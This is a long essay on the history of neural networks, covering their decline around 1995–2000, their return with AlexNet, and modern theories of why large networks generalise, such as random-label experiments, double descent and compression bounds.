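Neural networks were still gaining ground in the mid-1990s. In *Between the Booms*, a history in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh draws on an article he co-wrote in 1994, as a student at Manchester University, about its artificial intelligence group. The group's professor thought the field had perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. Students who started a year after Haigh learned about them in an ordinary second-year course. The new standard textbook, published by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in 1995, had a chapter on them among its 27.

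Neural networks were no longer popular by the end of the 1990s. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that they had been extremely popular early in the decade but had lost favour in the previous five years, which puts the change at about 1998. LeCun told Mitchell that the whole community had lost interest by the time his long paper on document recognition came out in 1998. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (2024) dates the start of the second "neural network winter" to 1990, which seems several years too early.

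The witnesses agree fairly well that machine-learning researchers turned away from neural networks between about 1995 and 2000. The SVM with slack variables, Vapnik's book and AdaBoost all date from 1995. Breiman's random forests came out in 2001, too late to have started the shift.

### Where neural networks stayed in use

Outside the conferences, people went on using neural networks. In 1996 NCR built the Bell Labs digit reader into machines that read cheques for banks. HNC, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen had co-founded in 1986, sold Falcon, a widely used system for detecting credit-card fraud. Psychologists continued to use backpropagation in their models of the mind.

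Research also continued, though with a smaller audience. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published LSTM in 1997, in the middle of the decline, and other researchers improved it over the next few years. LSTM did not appear at the computational-linguistics conference until 2013, but by 2017 it was the most influential algorithm there.

Neural networks still won a contest at the NIPS conference in 2003. Entrants had to work out which of many inputs were useful for making predictions, and the organisers kept the test set secret. The winning entry, by Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang, was a Bayesian combination of neural networks with two hidden layers. Schmidhuber mentions this result in the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), but also says that SVMs and other methods dominated many practical and commercial uses of pattern recognition around 2000.

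### Two bets

In 1995, just before the shift, Jackel and Vapnik made two written bets. Jackel, who ran the neural-network group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with clear conditions and bounds, explaining why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, with the proviso that he would still win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks of that kind.

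Jackel and Vapnik each lost the bet he had proposed. Bartlett's 1998 bounds were much too loose to explain the error rate of a network of any depth, though a generous judge might have counted them in Jackel's favor. Vapnik's prediction also clearly failed. Simard and colleagues set a new record on MNIST in 2003 with a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, and by then LeCun was working on networks again.

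The bets are useful evidence because the two men made them before anyone knew how things would turn out. Neither disputed that large networks worked well with plenty of data. They disagreed about whether anyone would soon explain why, and whether people would keep using a method nobody could explain. Vapnik expected the lack of an explanation to count heavily against networks, and for several years it seems to have done so.

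Vapnik's later objections were of the same kind. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports a discussion in which he acknowledged that deep learning solved practical problems well. But he said that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not, and that in his career the devil had always appeared as brute force. He thought deep learning and big data had some element of brute force.

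### A preference for theory

LeCun has long argued that researchers dropped neural networks because they preferred methods they could prove theorems about. In 2017, after Ali Rahimi used an award speech at NIPS to compare current machine learning to alchemy, LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that this attitude had made the community abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. He said researchers had turned to "provable" convex methods because training a network came with no guarantee of success. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light because the light is there.

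He also argued that useful inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics.

Other people's memories support part of this. In a 2021 interview that Liu quotes, the interviewer recalls Daphne Koller, a leading researcher on probabilistic models, saying in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Mitchell recalls that speakers made a point of saying they worked on "principled" Bayesian methods. These are only recollections, but they describe people who knew that neural networks performed well and still preferred other methods.

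LeCun goes too far, however, when he says that the neglected methods worked better. They had no clear advantage on text or on tables of mixed data, so researchers working on those problems could abandon them without ignoring evidence.

The popularity of random forests shows that researchers did not insist on theorems for everything either. Koller and Mitchell's speakers wanted methods that followed from a clear statement of the problem, and were not asking for a generalisation bound. Minimising a convex loss or applying the rules of probability to a model would meet this standard, but a recipe for a neural network would not, because it involved many unexplained choices.

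### "Arcane black magic"

Those choices were also a practical problem. Simard and colleagues believed that research had slowed because people thought that neural networks "require arcane black magic to get best results". Users had far more to decide than with an SVM, and different choices could give quite different results. They had to decide which of many optional techniques to use, such as momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, and separate step sizes for different parts of the network.

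Convolutional networks were especially hard to program, and Simard and colleagues thought this was why engineers had not taken them up. In the usual backward pass, each unit collects slopes from all the units it feeds. Units near the edge of a picture feed fewer of these than units in the middle, so the program needs many special cases. Simard and colleagues reversed the procedure, so that each unit sends its slope back to the fixed number of units that feed it.

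Bugs were also hard to notice. A program with a bug may still learn, only less well, because training adjusts the weights to make up for the error. To catch them, Simard and colleagues tested each part of a network separately. They changed an input or a weight by a tiny amount, measured how the output changed, and checked whether backpropagation gave the same slope.

LeCun had faced these problems much earlier, when he and Bottou had to write their own simulator, including a version of the programming language Lisp to control it, before his first experiments with convolutional networks. He spent so much of his time in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto working on this program that Hinton thought he was doing nothing. By 2000, anyone could download SVM software for free.

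Some early successes also seemed to come from excessive tinkering. In the 2021 interview, Norvig remembered researchers discussing what to change in a network because of "sample number 347". He called this over-tuning to the data, but added that the good results should have been a sign that the approach was right.

Simard and colleagues tried to show that neural networks could be trained without special tricks. Their network used small random starting weights and a step size of 0.005, which they multiplied by 0.3 after every 100 passes through the data. They found that momentum and several other techniques did not help, and suspected that some of the older tricks had only been ways of coping with slow computers.

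The difficulty of using neural networks fits the timing quite well. After 1995 a much easier method, the SVM, was available, although networks were no harder to train than before. Difficulty of use also explains why the SVM appealed to people who had never read a proof about it, which a preference for theory does not. But this explanation applies mainly to people who had to train their own networks, since banks and card companies could pay for experts.

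### Slow computers and small datasets

Hinton, who helped to make backpropagation famous in 1986, thinks that the method was sound but that computers at the time of the decline were thousands of times too slow, and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, for it to work well. He rejects the popular explanation, based on a belief common in the late 1990s, that backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers except in convolutional networks.

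He adds that researchers started their deep networks with weights that were too small. As the slope of the error passes back through a layer, it is multiplied by a weight and by the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most ¼ for the usual version with outputs between 0 and 1. If a typical weight is 0.4, each layer multiplies the slope along any one path by at most 0.1. After five layers, at most a hundred-thousandth of it is left, and the first layers hardly learn. Larger starting weights would have helped even on a slow computer, so this part of the explanation, like the black magic, is about know-how.

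A lack of computing power held researchers back. In the 1980s, Norvig and other graduate students at Berkeley built a small neural network that learned exclusive-or. When they gave it a real problem, it ran for a night and a day without converging on a solution, so they went back to systems based on hand-written knowledge. Data was scarce too. LeCun remembers that the collection of about 7,000 postal digits he found at Bell Labs in 1988 seemed huge.

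But slow computers explain why neural networks did not achieve more, not why interest in them fell. SVMs were also slow to train, and computers were much faster in 1998, when interest in neural networks was low, than in 1990, when it was high. Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware became 1.5 orders of magnitude faster, or about 30 times, in the eight years before 2003. At that rate, the 20 days that LeNet 5 needed for training in 1995 would have shrunk to about 15 hours by 2003. Yet LeCun says that conferences rejected most papers on neural networks until 2007 or 2008.

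Dataset size is a better explanation, because it affected the two methods differently. Hinton distinguishes two kinds of problem. In the first, typical of statistics, the data have fewer than a hundred or so dimensions, a lot of noise and fairly simple structure, and the main difficulty is to avoid mistaking noise for structure. In the second, typical of images and speech, the data have little noise but a lot of complicated structure, and the difficulty is to find a good way to represent it. Hinton accepts that an SVM is a sensible choice for the first kind. But an SVM learns only one layer of weights, so it cannot build up representations in stages.

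Vapnik had designed his approach for small samples, and in the late 1990s most labelled datasets were small. With 10,000 news stories or 60 patients, a method that controlled overfitting well had an advantage over one that could learn its own features but needed far more examples. Choosing the first method was therefore reasonable at the time, even though it looked like a mistake once large datasets existed. Researchers had less reason to conclude that neural networks had no future, since the results on distorted digits already showed how much these networks gained from extra data.

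### The turn to probability

Bayesian networks, as well as SVMs, drew researchers away from neural networks. LeCun told Mitchell that Bayesian networks and kernel methods, which include SVMs, had together pushed neural networks out. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s, independently of Vapnik's work, to let programs reason about uncertain beliefs, and published the main book on them in 1988. Each quantity in a Bayesian network, such as a disease or a symptom, depends directly on only a few others, and observing some quantities changes the probabilities of the rest.

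At first people mostly built Bayesian networks by hand. LeCun remembers that they became linked with machine learning at an annual workshop in Snowbird, Utah, which Jackel largely ran. Michael Jordan, who had met LeCun at a summer school on neural networks in 1986, suggested inviting experts on Bayesian networks to teach the others. People then began to train the networks from data. LeCun found the results interesting but shallow, because the networks did not learn new representations.

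Neural-network researchers had thus invited one of their main rivals to their own meeting. Communications of the ACM quotes Russell as saying that leading researchers "from both the logical and the neural-network camps" took up probabilistic methods within a few years. For these people the change was more a move to a neighbouring subject than a defeat. There they could build knowledge into a model and get probabilities out of it, and an SVM needs extra work to do either.

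Language research turned to probability even earlier. Communications of the ACM traces the change to Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which began using hidden Markov models to recognise speech in the 1970s. The group needed a great deal of English text and found most of it in about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against an antitrust case. Such statistical methods were mainstream in the field by about 1992. When the SVM reached the field in 2000, researchers were already used to learning from data and had good ways to compare methods.

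### The break-up of AT&T

The strongest group working on convolutional networks lost its project for reasons unrelated to theory when AT&T split up in 1996. LeCun stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had turned his networks into products went to a new company, Lucent, and the business that sold the cheque readers also became separate. The patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, according to LeCun, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. He was depressed for a while because he could no longer work on the project he was proudest of.

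LeCun became head of a department and decided that the department would not work on neural networks or machine learning. For about five years he and Bottou developed DjVu, a way to compress scanned documents for the internet. The patents did not expire until 2007.

The split came just as interest in neural networks was starting to fall. Without it, a large team with a successful product might have kept researchers interested in convolutional networks through the late 1990s. But the split cannot explain why people elsewhere lost interest in other kinds of network, and LeCun himself cites the wider loss of interest as part of the background to his decision.

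### How much was due to Vapnik?

The timing best supports the explanations that involve a new alternative. Neural networks had been hard to train, slow and poorly understood since 1986, yet they became popular over the next decade. From about 1995, researchers could choose methods that were easier to use, more repeatable and better understood. The drawbacks of neural networks then mattered more, especially to people with small datasets.

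The SVM was probably the most important of these alternatives for classification. Vapnik deserves much of the credit for it, though his theory deserves less. The theory gave him a reason to look for a large margin, and it made the method respectable at conferences where people valued principled work. But convex training made the results repeatable, kernels from a rival laboratory in Moscow made curved boundaries possible, and users chose their settings by cross-validation. In 2000, someone might also try an SVM because the software was free and worked the first time, which had little to do with the VC dimension.

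Probabilistic models arguably contributed about as much as the SVM to the turn away from neural networks. Two of the three terms associated with acceptance at NIPS in 2000 came from probabilistic modelling, which also drew away people who might otherwise have continued to work on neural networks. In computational linguistics, probabilistic models led before the SVM did, and for three years after its first peak.

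Boosting arrived at the right time and had a strong theory, but there is less evidence that it drew people away from neural networks. It was not among the terms that Simard and colleagues listed, and it never led the rankings in computational linguistics. Its most visible success over a neural network, the Viola and Jones face detector, came in 2001. By then most machine-learning researchers had already turned away from neural networks, so boosting, like random forests, could only reinforce their choice.

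## Does the theory explain the neural networks that came back?

SVMs, boosting and probabilistic models dominated machine-learning research for about a decade, and neural networks returned in stages. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues trained deep networks one layer at a time. Each layer learned, without labels, to model the outputs of the layer below. This gave the weights a better starting point than small random numbers, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on graphics processors (GPUs), video-game chips that do many simple calculations at once. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the quality of the results surprised Hinton, who told an audience of about a thousand researchers to buy the same chips.

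The decisive result came in image recognition. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton, and later at Stanford, had collected ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled photographs, and ran a yearly contest on 1.4 million of them in 1,000 categories. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement from one year to the next. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. For about 15% of the test pictures, the right category was not among its five best guesses. The best rival, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of about 26% by the same measure.

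AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million parameters instead of 60,000. Li had calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label ImageNet, but workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing service did it in two. Two GPUs trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have. Training had also improved because AlexNet used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z) instead of a sigmoid. The slope of this function is 1 whenever the unit is active, so the error signal shrinks much less on its way back through the layers.

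None of these changes came from a generalisation bound. By Widrow's rule of thumb, a network with 60 million weights would have needed 400 million training examples to reach an error of 15%.

### The puzzle of 1995

This problem had already appeared on a small scale in the Bell Labs comparison of 1995, which Vapnik co-authored. Its fully connected network had about 123,300 weights and 60,000 training examples, yet it misread only 1.6% of the test digits. LeCun and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery", then and again in 1998, and suggested that gradient descent limits capacity by itself. While the weights are small, the layers together act almost like a single linear layer, so the network can do little more than a linear classifier, which needed only 4,010 parameters for the same pictures. The network can compute a wider range of functions as the weights grow. The team added that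 the idea needed better theory and more evidence.

Breiman raised the same question that year in an essay about refereeing conference papers. He asked why networks with so many parameters do not overfit, and why backpropagation does not end up in a poor local minimum. He thought the field would be better off with fewer theorems and more scientific inquiry.

### Networks that fit random labels

A good test of the Bell Labs idea is to train a network on labels with no pattern to learn. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained several standard networks without changing any settings. The table compares the results with those for the true labels.

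| Network | Parameters | Training error, random labels | Test error, true labels | Test error, true labels and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 0.2% | 23.9% | 22.6% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0.0% | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0.7% | 49.5% | 49.6% |

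After training on random labels, the networks were wrong on about 90% of the test pictures, no better than guessing. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the true ones. The networks could also fit pictures made of random noise. A larger network was trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures with random labels, and fitted 95% of them. Weight decay made little difference to the test error on true labels, so it cannot be the main reason these networks predict well.

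Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any labels. They choose a direction a in which no two inputs have the same value of a·x, and number the inputs in increasing order of that value. They then take ℓ hidden units that compute max(0, a·x − bⱼ), and place the thresholds so that the first unit is active for every input, the second for all but the first input, and so on. This lets them set the output weights one at a time, each fitting the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. The network has 2ℓ + d parameters, made up of d numbers for a, ℓ thresholds and ℓ output weights. For CIFAR-10, where ℓ = 50,000 and d = 3,072, that is 103,072 parameters.

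The experiment shows that a bound is vacuous if it depends only on which labels the network could fit. In the simpler case of two classes, if a set of classifiers can produce more than half of all possible labellings of ℓ pictures, the formula for the growth function implies that its VC dimension is at least about ℓ/2. The confidence term in the VC bound is then at least 1.09, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound based on Rademacher complexity is also vacuous, because that complexity is close to 1.

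Counting only the functions that gradient descent reaches does not help either, because gradient descent with the same settings reached the perfect fits to random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn stress this point in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026). This result rules out the simplest version of the Bell Labs idea, that training confines the network to a small set of functions. Gradient descent may still favour simple functions when they fit the data.

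Bounds based on uniform stability fail for a similar reason. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example never changes its loss on any example by much. This property doesn't depend on the labels, and it guarantees a small gap between training error and risk. On random labels the gap was 90 percentage points, so the algorithm cannot be stable enough for a useful guarantee.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as its margin, the size of its weights or how far it can be compressed. Such bounds on error can be low when the network is trained on true labels and high when it is trained on random ones.

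### Bounds based on the weights

Bartlett had shown in 1998 that small weights can matter more than few weights, but his bound did not apply to networks of ReLUs. Researchers therefore developed new ones after 2015. The main ingredient is the spectral norm of a layer, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. If each of five layers can stretch its input by a factor of 3, a small change in the picture can grow by a factor of up to 3⁵ = 243 before it reaches the output. A margin counts for little unless it is large compared with this product. Apart from constants and logarithms, a typical bound on the gap is

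(B/(Δ√ℓ)) × (product of the spectral norms) × (a measure of how far the weights moved in training),

where B is the largest length of an input and Δ the margin.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on networks with five layers of 1,024 units. They trained each network on MNIST until it classified 99% of its training digits with a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples ℓ grew, the test error fell roughly like 1/ℓ^0.43. But the weights also moved further and the spectral norms grew, so the bounds rose at least as fast as ℓ^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to about 30% of its previous value while the bounds became more than six times as large. This is a worse problem than looseness, because SRM needs bounds that at least fall when the test error falls.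 The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence itself, proving that it can fail even for the small set of classifiers that training produces, all of which predict well. In a simplified version of their linear example, each input has 10,001 coordinates. The first is the label, +1 or −1, and the others are independent normal noise with variance 0.02, so the squares of the noise coordinates add up to about 200. There are 100 training examples, and the weights are w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the result of one step of gradient descent from zero, up to a constant factor.

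The first weight is then 100. For a new example, the label contributes 100 to y(w·x), and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 20. The classifier is wrong only if the noise reaches −100, which happens about three times in ten million.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the classifier gets all 100 reversed examples wrong. Training added each example's noise to the weights, so the noise contributed +200 to that example's own output. With its sign reversed, it contributes −200, so y(w·x) is about 100 − 200 = −100.

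The reversed sample is just as likely to occur as the original. So for almost any sample we draw, training on its reversed version would give a classifier that has almost no risk but misclassifies every example in our sample. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this classifier, so the gap it allows between risk and error on the sample is nearly 1.

One could object that this classifier only does worse on the sample than on new data, which one-sided uniform convergence allows. Nagarajan and Kolter replied that nearly all known proofs use the two-sided version, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are almost vacuous in their examples. They also accepted that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay.

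Their result does not contradict the theorem that a classification problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, because that theorem is about success on every possible distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that here we want to explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

### Double descent

If a perfect fit can be harmless, the usual picture of test error, which falls and then rises as a model grows, must be incomplete. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the point where the model fits the training data perfectly. They trained a linear model with random features on 10,000 MNIST digits. As they added features, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. It then fell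 again, below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent. For a neural network trained on 4,000 digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs per digit. Random forests showed a similar curve.

A small least-squares problem shows why the peak occurs where a perfect fit first becomes possible. Suppose there is one training example, with output 1 and a single feature whose value is 0.1. The only weight that fits is 10, so the prediction for a new input of 1 is 10. Now add a second feature, with value 1 in the training example. Many pairs of weights fit perfectly, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about (0.10, 0.99), predicts 1.09 for the new input (1, 1). The second feature allows a perfect fit without a large weight.

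Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, analysed the whole curve for least squares with independent normal features. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of many features, and the model uses p of them. Let v be the part of the output's variance that comes from these p features and u the part that comes from the rest. The expected squared error on new data is

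u(1 + p/(ℓ − p − 1)) for p ≤ ℓ − 2,

v(1 − ℓ/p) + u(1 + ℓ/(p − ℓ − 1)) for p ≥ ℓ + 2,

if the program picks the smallest weights whenever several sets fit perfectly. The features left out act as noise. When p is close to ℓ, the model can only just fit this noise and needs enormous weights to do it. When p is much larger, the noise spreads thinly over many weights. The term v(1 − ℓ/p) is the part of the true weights that ℓ examples cannot reveal.

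For example, suppose there are 200 features and 100 training examples. The first ten features account for 40% of the variance and the other 190 share the remaining 60% equally.

| Features used, p | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 3.8 |
| 98 | 32 |
| 102 | 31 |
| 110 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.50 |

A user who stopped at the first minimum would choose ten features and get an error of 0.67, while using all 200 gives 0.50. If every feature except the ten strong ones were pure noise, the first minimum would be the better choice. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues found double descent in a similar linear model and in one with features from a random network layer.

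Physicists had seen the peak long before. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces such results back to 1989, and LeCun co-authored one of the early papers in 1991.

Double descent shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity, as Vapnik had long argued. Belkin and colleagues' explanation is also close to his. A larger set of functions contains smoother ones that fit the data, just as a larger feature space may contain a hyperplane with a wider margin. But margin theory did not predict a second descent, and it does not cover problems such as least squares, where the outputs are numbers.

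Large networks are not always past the peak. By the same count, fitting ImageNet's million pictures and thousand categories perfectly might take about a billion parameters. AlexNet had far fewer, so Belkin and colleagues thought the older curve described such networks better. The count is only a rough guide, since the network that fitted 95% of the random labels given to ImageNet's pictures also had far fewer than a billion parameters.

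### Bounds from compression

The most successful bounds for large networks do not measure the capacity of the whole set of functions. Before seeing the data, the user gives every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each function with its own small chance of failure, ηP(h). These chances add up to at most η, so with a probability of at least 1 − η, for all functions at once,

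R(h) ≤ E(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/η)) / (2ℓ)].

If C bits are enough to describe h in a code fixed beforehand, we can set P(h) = 2^(−C). The bound then depends on C and not on how many other functions the network could compute. At 32 bits per parameter, the Inception network in the table takes up about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the square root is 19, which makes the bound useless. If someone could compress the network to 1,000 bytes without increasing its training error, the square root would be 0.24.

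This is close to Vapnik's message-length bound from the 1990s, and a compressed file format for trained networks supplies the codebook that he thought would be hard to build. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to a small subspace of the weights and rounded the results. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that they bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% probability. Zhang and colleagues measured a test error of 14% for Inception, so the bound is at least in a useful range.

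PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single function with a random choice among similar ones. If a weight can vary over a tenth of its plausible range without harming the fit, specifying it takes only about three bits. Dziugaite and Roy used this idea in 2017 to get a non-vacuous bound for networks trained on MNIST. The bound correctly became vacuous when the labels were random.

Nagarajan and Kolter noted that the earlier of these guarantees applied only to a network that had been compressed, randomised or otherwise modified, not to the network people used. Litman and Guo (2026) add in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* that PAC-Bayes bounds become useful at practical scale only when the user tunes P along the training path.

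For language models, the usual loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token, a word or part of a word. A model that picks at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss by counting the features active inside a model instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.8 bits and the measured loss is 7.4. A loss of 7.4 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 1 in 165, and 14.8 bits to giving it 1 in 29,000. The bound is lower than the loss from random guessing, so it is not vacuous, but it guarantees very little. When it is calculated from a sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, it rises to 20.1 bits, which is worse than guessing.

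Other bounds are more useful for their trends than for their values. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) considers models that grow in step with their training text, so the number of parameters per token stays about the same. The larger models' losses vary less, and they lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded, so the bound on the generalization gap shrinks as the models grow. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to models trained by trial and error on tasks whose answers a program can check.

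### Wide networks as kernel machines

A different reply connects large networks to the methods that had displaced them. Let w₀ be the starting weights. If training changes them only a little, then

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀),

where g(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start. This is a linear model with the features g(x), and its kernel is K(x, z) = g(x)·g(z). In 2018 Jacot and colleagues showed that in very wide networks, with a suitable scaling of the weights, each weight moves so little that this kernel stays fixed throughout training. They called it the neural tangent kernel. With the squared error, training is then a convex problem, and the older bounds for kernel methods apply.

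But a network with a fixed kernel doesn't learn its own features, and learning them was the main advantage neural networks had over SVMs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the result depends on how one scales the weights and step sizes as the network gets wider. One scaling freezes the features and another lets them change, and most tasks need the second. In an experiment by Litman and Guo, the change in the kernel during training reached 4.8 times the kernel's original size.

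Litman and Guo therefore follow the kernel as it changes. They divide the possible changes in the training outputs into directions in which training reduced the loss and directions in which it had no effect. They prove that errors left in the second group do not affect predictions for new inputs, so noise there is harmless. This may explain why some networks predict well despite wrong labels in their training data. But the calculation requires a record of the training run, so it cannot give a guarantee before training.

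### Was there ever a mystery?

Wilson thinks that most of the puzzle comes from using the wrong theory. Bounds like the one based on file size are decades old and do not penalise a model for being able to fit noise. In Wilson's view, a good learner combines a very flexible set of functions with a mild preference for simple ones. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. It fits a smooth curve when the data follow one, and it can fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, the Bayesian relative of a kernel machine, reproduced the pattern that Zhang and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

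Other methods had already posed the same problem in the 1990s. Burges was puzzled that Gaussian SVMs predicted well despite an infinite VC dimension, and both AdaBoost and random forests could fit their training sets perfectly without overfitting much.

Wilson also doubts that gradient descent is the main source of the preference for simple functions. Madhow and Wang (2026) give the strongest theoretical case for this view in *Deep lifts*. They imagine a learner that picks weights completely at random from all those that fit the training data. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but it doesn't itself favor simple functions.

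Suppose a fraction 2^(−C) of all weight settings compute a function that is right everywhere. A setting with a risk above ε fits all ℓ examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^ℓ. Once this is much smaller than 2^(−C), nearly all the settings that fit the data have a risk of at most ε. If C = 1,000 and ℓ = 60,000, a setting that fits the data is very unlikely to have a risk above about 1.2%. The argument works no matter how many settings have a risk above ε.

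The remaining question is how large the good share is. Madhow and Wang prove that if a small ReLU network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then a great many settings of a network of width W and depth D imitate it closely. The risk of the random learner is then roughly at most

wdWD/ℓ,

apart from logarithms and constants. A network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 has about ten million weights. If a network with w = 10 and d = 3 is enough, wdWD is only 300,000. Earlier results of this kind needed weights restricted to a fixed list of values. The theorem also covers some wrong labels, but if they make up a fixed share of the data, the bound is roughly that share multiplied by W, which is useless for a wide network unless errors are very rare.

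Sterkenburg and colleagues make the best case against Wilson's conclusion. The VC theorems connect success to the capacity of a set of functions, without assuming that the truth is simple. The new explanations rely on the simplicity of a single function, and that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. For example, a file format that makes one network's file short can make another's long. The compression bound holds for any P, but it is tight only if P gives a large weight to the functions that fit the data, and whether it does depends on the data. In their view, calling the heavily weighted functions "simple" obscures this assumption without justifying it.

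They are right that something is missing, but the bounds are still valid. A short file and a low training error guarantee a low risk, whatever the distribution of the data. The bound does not explain why networks trained on photographs or text are so compressible. Madhow and Wang likewise assume that a small network can explain the data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) suggests that some such assumption is unavoidable. It proves that in over-parameterised settings, under its definitions, no bound can be tight in every case without assumptions about the algorithm or the distribution.

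Simon and colleagues want to look for the answer in the training process and the structure of natural data. They propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict the typical behaviour of networks instead of bounding the worst case. This approach already has some practical results. With the scaling that lets features change, the best step size stays nearly the same as a network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

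### What remains useful

Much of the framework from the 1960s is still in everyday use. Engineers train a language model by minimising the average of −ln p over the tokens in its training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is maximum likelihood, one of Vapnik's own examples of ERM. The basic principle is the same even though gradient descent may not find the minimum and later training stages often maximise a reward instead.

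Held-out testing is as reliable for large models as for small ones, because Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the size of the model. If a model is trained on each piece of text only once, its loss on each new batch, measured before the weights change, also works like a held-out test. Overfitting is then much less of a concern than it was with the handwritten digits, which networks were trained on many times.

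The idea that capacity differs from the number of parameters has also held up well. Researchers now measure it by the size of the weights, the margin or the length of a compressed file. Weight decay and distorted training examples still help, but networks could predict well on CIFAR-10 without them.

Developers no longer use the VC bound to choose the size of a network. The bound is vacuous once the VC dimension, h, exceeds about 37% of the number of examples. If h were equal to the number of parameters, the bound would have limited a network trained on the 1.4 million ImageNet pictures to about 500,000 parameters, less than one hundredth of the number in AlexNet. Developers now train a series of smaller models, measure how the loss falls as model size and data increase, and extrapolate to larger models.

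### One fixed distribution

All of these guarantees apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. With the original NIST digits, contestants had errors below 1% on held-out digits from the training collection but did much worse on the official test set, which came from a different source. LeCun and colleagues could not use their full set of tools, including SRM, until they had mixed the two collections.

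The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this, because nobody has a random sample of everything people will ask. Web pages differ from the requests users type, and users ask for new things once they learn what a model can do. When a model takes many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, its actions affect its later inputs, so those inputs are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution.

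Wilson notes that recent bounds for language models account for the dependence between neighbouring tokens in a text. But a bound on the loss for text like the training text does not limit how often the model answers a new kind of question incorrectly.
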